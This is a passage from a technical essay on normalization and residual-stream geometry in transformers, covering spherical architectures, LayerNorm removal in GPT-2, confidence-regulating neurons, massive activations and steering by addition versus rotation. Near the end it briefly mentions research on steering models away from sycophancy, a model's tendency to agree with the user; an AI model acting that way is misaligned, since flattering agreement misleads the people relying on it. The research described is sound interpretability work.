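Pre-norm was best at 12 layers, and SpheretNorm was best at 24 and 36. GeoNorm was worse than pre-norm in five of the six settings, and in the sixth the pre-norm run had become unstable. A fixed length therefore does not guarantee good results.

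SpheretNorm's largest advantage, at 24 layers on FineWeb-Edu, is its least convincing because the 24-layer model has a lower loss than the 36-layer one. The other two SpheretNorm variants show the same reversal, while all the other designs improve by about 0.05 or more with the added depth. Until someone repeats the 24-layer run, the 36-layer results are safer evidence. At that depth, SpheretNorm's advantage over output normalization is only 0.01 on one dataset and 0.03 on the other, and with a single seed, differences of that size could be chance.

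### Shrinking the sphere with depth

LayerNorm Scaling, proposed in 2025, keeps pre-norm but multiplies the normalized vector entering layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. The sphere of standardized vectors therefore shrinks with depth, and at layer 32 its radius is 18 percent of its radius at layer 1. The method is meant to stop the residual stream from growing so much that deep layers lose their influence.

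A simple calculation shows how strongly it can slow growth. Suppose each layer writes a vector orthogonal to the stream, with a length proportional to that of its input. After 32 layers without scaling, the sum is $\sqrt{32} = 5.7$ times as long as the first update. With scaling, it is

$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{32}} \approx 2.0$$

times as long. But the last update shrinks even more than the stream does. It is about 9 percent as long as the stream it joins, against 18 percent without scaling. In this simple model, the method reduces the influence of the last layer. Any benefit must come from how the model trains afterwards, for example if the scaling keeps growth from becoming exponential.

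Zhang and colleagues chose the same factor of $1/\sqrt{l}$ over $1/l$ for SpheretNorm's step sizes. This gives some support to gradually reducing the influence of deeper updates, but it doesn't test LayerNorm Scaling itself, because SpheretNorm has no growth to correct.

### Whether the stream needs to grow

A commenter suggested that Heimersheim and Turner shrink the residual stream at every layer and check whether the model still needs ever-larger updates. The spherical designs come close to this test, because restoring a fixed length after each update makes old content fade automatically. SpheretNorm and Franke and colleagues' design both trained at least as well as pre-norm in most of the larger settings tested, so a transformer of this size can learn language well without letting the stream's length grow freely.

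Kan and colleagues ran a less drastic version of the same test, multiplying every update by 0.1 before adding it. This slowed growth considerably. The pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters had a validation loss of 2.88 with and without this factor. The output-normalized models improved slightly with it at all three sizes, and the 1.5B output-normalized model reached 2.87.

Growth may still serve a purpose in ordinary models despite these results, because the spherical designs replace it with learned step sizes that directly control how far each block turns the stream. A pre-norm model has no such setting and can get a similar effect only by changing the lengths of its updates relative to the stream.

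The main reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues tested no model deeper than 36 layers or larger than 0.77 billion parameters, a limit they acknowledge. Exponential growth compounds with depth, so a fixed length could help or hurt more in an 80-layer model. Rankings also changed within the range they tested. DynamicTanh was about 0.5 worse than pre-norm at 12 layers but level with it at 36. It also slightly beat pre-norm in the 7B comparison by Shangwen Sun and colleagues.

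### Placement in released models

Released models provide some evidence at larger scale, but their developers change many things at once. The normalization placements below come from research papers that describe the models, not from the developers' own reports.

| Placement | Models |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Llama, and models that follow its design, such as Qwen and Mistral |
| Normalization on both block input and output | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |
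| Normalization on block output, with normalized queries and keys | OLMo 2 |

Kan and colleagues cite Gemma 3 as another model that uses output normalization, and note that the documentation for the Gemma and OLMo models gives little explanation for the choice. Gemma and OLMo show that output normalization works in large training runs, but not that pre-norm would have done worse in the same runs. None of the models listed in these papers keeps its residual stream at a fixed length.

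## Experiments that edit trained models

The spherical designs show that a transformer can learn with a different geometry, but not how a trained pre-norm model uses its own. Researchers study that by editing trained models, most directly by removing the normalization.

### Replacing the division with a constant

The model's weights can absorb LayerNorm's gain, bias and mean subtraction, which leaves only the division by each token's standard deviation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced that standard deviation in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. The normalization then becomes a linear map plus a bias, so making a residual vector 20 percent longer also makes the block input 20 percent longer before the bias is added.

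The idea is reasonable because the residual vectors of ordinary tokens have fairly similar lengths within a layer. But freezing every normalization at once ruined the model, and fine-tuning could not repair it. Heimersheim therefore spread the edit over a fine-tuning run:

1. Fine-tune for about 200 steps with all normalizations in place.
2. Freeze the normalizations before the feed-forward blocks, layer by layer, with some training after each.
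3. Do the same before the attention blocks, first for the queries and keys, then for the values, which were more sensitive.
4. Freeze the final normalization.
5. Until now, the first token and end-of-text tokens have had their own, larger constant. Remove this exception.

A typical run used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. The best edited model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, against 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that Heimersheim fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm intact. On the Pile, a broader text collection, the gap was 0.05. He estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

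*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to all four GPT-2 sizes and adds a penalty that pushes the tokens' standard deviations at the end of the model toward their average. The table gives losses on OpenWebText after equal amounts of fine-tuning.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
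| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so the division seems to give a small but lasting benefit. The edited GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few sequences from the Pile, which raised its mean loss on that dataset to 130. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

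Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm isn't essential at inference in "these models". The evidence supports this narrower claim much better.

### What changed inside the edited models

In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual vector normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the edited model, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500 at every layer, similar to that of other tokens. The penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. The change probably occurs because a constant divisor would pass a sevenfold difference in length to the block input.

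The attention sink mostly persisted. The share of heads in which the first token received at least 30 percent of the attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. This agrees with the training experiments, where sinks also persisted without the spikes.

Removing the division also made direct logit attribution exact. This method estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributed to a token's logit. It divides the component's output vector by the final normalization's divisor and multiplies the result by the output matrix. When the division is present, the estimate is inexact because it treats the divisor as fixed, although deleting the vector would change it.

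Suppose the last residual vector has length 100, and one head wrote a part of length 30, perpendicular to the rest. That part adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and the rest adds 15. Without the head, the vector's length falls to 95.4, so the rest is 4.8 percent larger after normalization than it was with the head, and its contribution rises to 15.7. The logit therefore drops from 16 to 15.7, so the head's true effect is about 0.3, while direct logit attribution gives 1.

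In the original GPT-2 small, the average attribution error was 49 percent of the average true effect. In the edited model it was necessarily zero, because the logits are a plain sum of the components' contributions. The attributions are exact only for the edited model and may not apply to the original.

Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate on 480 prompts in which the model must choose the right name. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of its error, but other nonlinear steps, such as the attention weights, probably cause it.

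### Neurons that lower confidence by adding length

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that models use the division in normalization in a way that direct logit attribution misses. Some neurons in the last feed-forward block have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly, because they write along directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

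Write the last residual vector as $a + b$, where $b$ lies in these unread directions and $a$ is perpendicular to it. With the final gain folded into the output matrix $W$, and mean subtraction left out, the logits are

$$W\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{a+b}{\|a+b\|} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\;Wa}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}}$$

The vector $b$ disappears from the numerator but not from the denominator. If $a$ has length 100 and the neurons add a $b$ of length 75, the total length rises from 100 to 125, and all logits shrink to 80 percent of their previous values, which leaves their ranking unchanged. If the top token's logit was 5 above the next highest, it is now 4 above, so the odds between the two tokens fall from 148:1 to 55:1.

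To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They did this once while recomputing the final divisor and once while holding it at its old value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six confidence neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so the mechanism works with RMSNorm too.

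These neurons appear to limit the loss from confident mistakes. When a passage of 100 tokens repeats, GPT-2 small predicts the second copy with high confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept one confidence neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 percent. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident errors.

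Length therefore carries information here, even though the final normalization resets the activation vector's total length. The model uses the length of the unread part relative to the rest, and normalization preserves this ratio in the vector's direction.

With a constant divisor, the unread part can no longer affect the other logits. In the edited GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest confidence neurons at their averages had no effect on the loss. The edited model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues report 0.0019 for the original model, but their confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests they meant 0.019.

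### The final normalization and the limits of removal

The loss of these neurons may not be the whole cause of the overconfidence. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that without a final normalization, training can lower the loss just by lengthening the last residual vector whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. This scales up all the logits and makes the model more certain. A final normalization prevents this because it makes the prediction independent of the vector's length.

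In their small models, the logits grew rapidly after the final normalization was removed, and a penalty that tied the length to a fixed target mostly stopped the growth. Baroni and colleagues' penalty uses an average that can drift, so it may not have prevented the same growth in GPT-2. Comparing the calibration of models with and without the final normalization would help separate the two causes.

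Kanavalau and colleagues also repeated the removal on GPT-2, fading out all the chosen normalizations together. In GPT-2 XL, the loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.53 when they kept the final normalization and 2.65 when they removed it too. Removing LayerNorm therefore does not inevitably lead to the earlier loss of 130.

The GPT-2 results concern inference, because the models had first trained with LayerNorm and had weights that suited it. Kanavalau and colleagues came closer to testing training itself, using models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They kept normalization through the learning-rate warm-up, then gradually removed all but the final normalization layer. The loss ended 0.7 to 1.5 percent higher. So small models can finish training without normalization inside the layers, but this doesn't show that they could start without it. All five of Kan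 and colleagues' GPT-2 runs with no normalization diverged.

Larger models may be harder to edit because of their spike tokens. If a constant divisor is right for ordinary tokens of length 64, the standardized vector for a spike token of length 1,120 will be 17.5 times too long. Fine-tuning removed this problem in GPT-2, but Kanavalau and colleagues leave open whether it would also work for the extreme activations of modern models.

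### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Mingjie Sun and colleagues edited the massive activations in Llama 2 without changing the normalization or fine-tuning the model. They changed the values only in the layer where the massive activations first appear, then ran the rest of the model as usual. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

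| Edit | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.8% | 5,729 | 37.5% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.9% | 4.88 | 71.9% |

Zeroing a handful of numbers reduced both models to roughly the level of guessing, which would score about 40 percent on these questions. Both models worked normally when those numbers were set to their mean values instead.

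The geometry explains much of this contrast. In the earlier example of a spike token, zeroing the two spikes turns the vector by 87 degrees, and normalization then scales the ordinary coordinates back up to full size. Later blocks therefore receive an unfamiliar vector at the position many heads attend to. Setting the spikes to their mean values barely changes the vector's direction, especially if both spikes change by the same percentage.

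As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size. This control is weak because it changes a coordinate by around 0.2, while the main edit changes one by up to 2,622. Moving ordinary coordinates by thousands would better show whether the model needs these particular values or just can't tolerate such a large change.

The collapse also doesn't prove that a transformer needs massive activations. GPT-2 lost its long first-token vector during LayerNorm removal and its loss rose only slightly, but in that case the other weights had time to adapt.

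*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) applies both edits to a wider range of models, including GPT-2, Falcon, OPT and Phi-2. It computes the mean values on one text collection, with separate means for first tokens and later ones, and measures perplexity on three others. This is a good test of whether the values are constants, because a mean that suited only one kind of text would raise perplexity on the others.

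### How far an added vector turns the stream

Researchers make other edits to change what a model writes. In activation steering, they add a vector to the residual stream at some layer to make the output more positive or more truthful, for example. To make the vector, they often take the difference between the average residual vectors of positive and negative examples and scale it to a chosen strength.

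An edit of length $\alpha$ perpendicular to a residual vector of length $r$ turns that vector by $\arctan(\alpha/r)$, so the same edit's effect on the next block's input depends strongly on $r$.

| Length of residual vector | Turn from an edit of length 10 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.3° |
| 500 | 1.1° |
| 1,120 (spike token) | 0.5° |

The edit need not be perpendicular. Let $s$ be the steering direction, with length 1, and let $c$ be its cosine with the residual vector. After the addition, the cosine is

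$$c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{\sqrt{r^2 + 2rc\alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

Setting $\alpha = \kappa r$ cancels $r$ and leaves

$$c' = \frac{c + \kappa}{\sqrt{1 + 2c\kappa + \kappa^2}}$$

If two residual vectors have the same starting cosine with their edits, they therefore turn by the same angle only if each edit is the same fraction of its vector's length. In GPT-2 XL, where the residual stream grows about eightfold, an edit in the last layer must be about eight times as long as one in the first to produce the same turn.

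*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the steering strength as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the length of each token's activation vector. At a strength of 1, an edit perpendicular to the vector turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41 percent longer.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may fail because different inputs need different strengths. Differences in residual length probably explain only a little of this variation in Llama and Qwen. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* measured residual lengths at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through each model. Their standard deviation was 4 to 15 percent of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, depending on the text, but 17 to 88 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

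### Addition and rotation to the same direction

Addition changes the length of the residual vector as well as its direction. Spherical methods rotate the vector toward $s$ and keep its length. To reach a target cosine $\gamma$ by addition, the edit needs the strength

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

For a residual vector that starts perpendicular to $s$, the two methods compare as follows, with all lengths as multiples of $r$.

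| Target cosine | Edit length | Final length, addition | Original content left, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

The next block gets the same normalized input in both cases, because the two results have the same direction and normalization removes the difference in length. That difference matters when the block adds its output. A perpendicular update of length $0.2r$ turns the rotated vector by 11.3 degrees. Addition leaves a longer vector, and at a target cosine of 0.7 the same update turns it by only 8.1 degrees. Rotation also shrinks the original content, so later updates outweigh it more easily.

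*A Geometric Account* (Aparin and Gaintseva) compared steering by rotation with steering by addition at matched cosines in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and measured side effects by perplexity on WikiText and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two methods behaved alike at low strengths, but at high strengths rotation led to much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than addition, while the effect on the steered behaviour was similar on average.

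They then rotated the vector to a cosine of 0.7 and multiplied the result by different factors. Making it 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the behaviour scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest factor they tried, the best length may be greater. They attribute the improvement to a longer vector having more capacity for other information. But the next block receives the same input at any length, so the benefit must come from how later updates combine with the residual stream.

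However, when they added the same vector to every token, resetting the lengths afterwards hardly affected perplexity. Spike tokens might explain the difference. Adding a vector of length 49 turns an ordinary vector of length 50 by 44 degrees but a spike token of length 1,120 by only 2.5 degrees, so the spike token stays nearly intact with or without the reset. Rotating every token to a cosine of 0.7 with its original direction turns the spike token as far as the others and cuts its spikes to 71 percent of their original size. Late blocks that cancel the spikes by writing the opposite values could then overshoot. Repeating the comparison without editing the first token would test this.

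### Whether these comparisons test the sphere

The usual argument for rotation is that a residual vector's direction encodes concepts and its length does not. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this separately from the steering by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from the raw residual vectors, from the same vectors scaled to length 1, and from the lengths alone. Scaling barely changed accuracy, and the classifiers trained on lengths alone performed near chance.

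This is weak evidence in Llama and Qwen, because the vectors vary so little in length that scaling them to length 1 barely changes the data. Gemma is a better test because its lengths vary widely, and the result was the same there. Direction therefore seems to encode these concepts, but the perplexity results show that this doesn't imply an edit should preserve length.

Other comparisons test a particular steering method more than they test the spherical explanation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared rotation with addition when both had the same size of side effect on neutral text. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the best steering direction depended on whether the method was rotation or addition. In some other cases, rotation never reached the required side effect, so the two methods couldn't be compared.

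That study used Spherical Steering, a 2026 method that, according to *Steering Geometry* (2026), rotates a vector only if it lies close enough to the undesired direction. This condition, called a gate, makes the results hard to interpret because an advantage could come from choosing which tokens to edit rather than from preserving the length of their vectors. The study acknowledges the problem but did not run an ungated version.

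Rotation had little effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested Angular Steering, which rotates only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen plane, and found an average gain of 2.2 percentage points. The method rotates that part to the same angle for every input, which discards differences in angle between inputs. The poor result may be due to this loss rather than to preserving the vector's length.

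*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that, in safety steering, a spherical update defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. It attributes the difference to rotation, based on a two-dimensional plot of the activations before and after each edit. Rescaling the additively edited activations to their original length would test this more directly by showing whether the extra length caused the difference.
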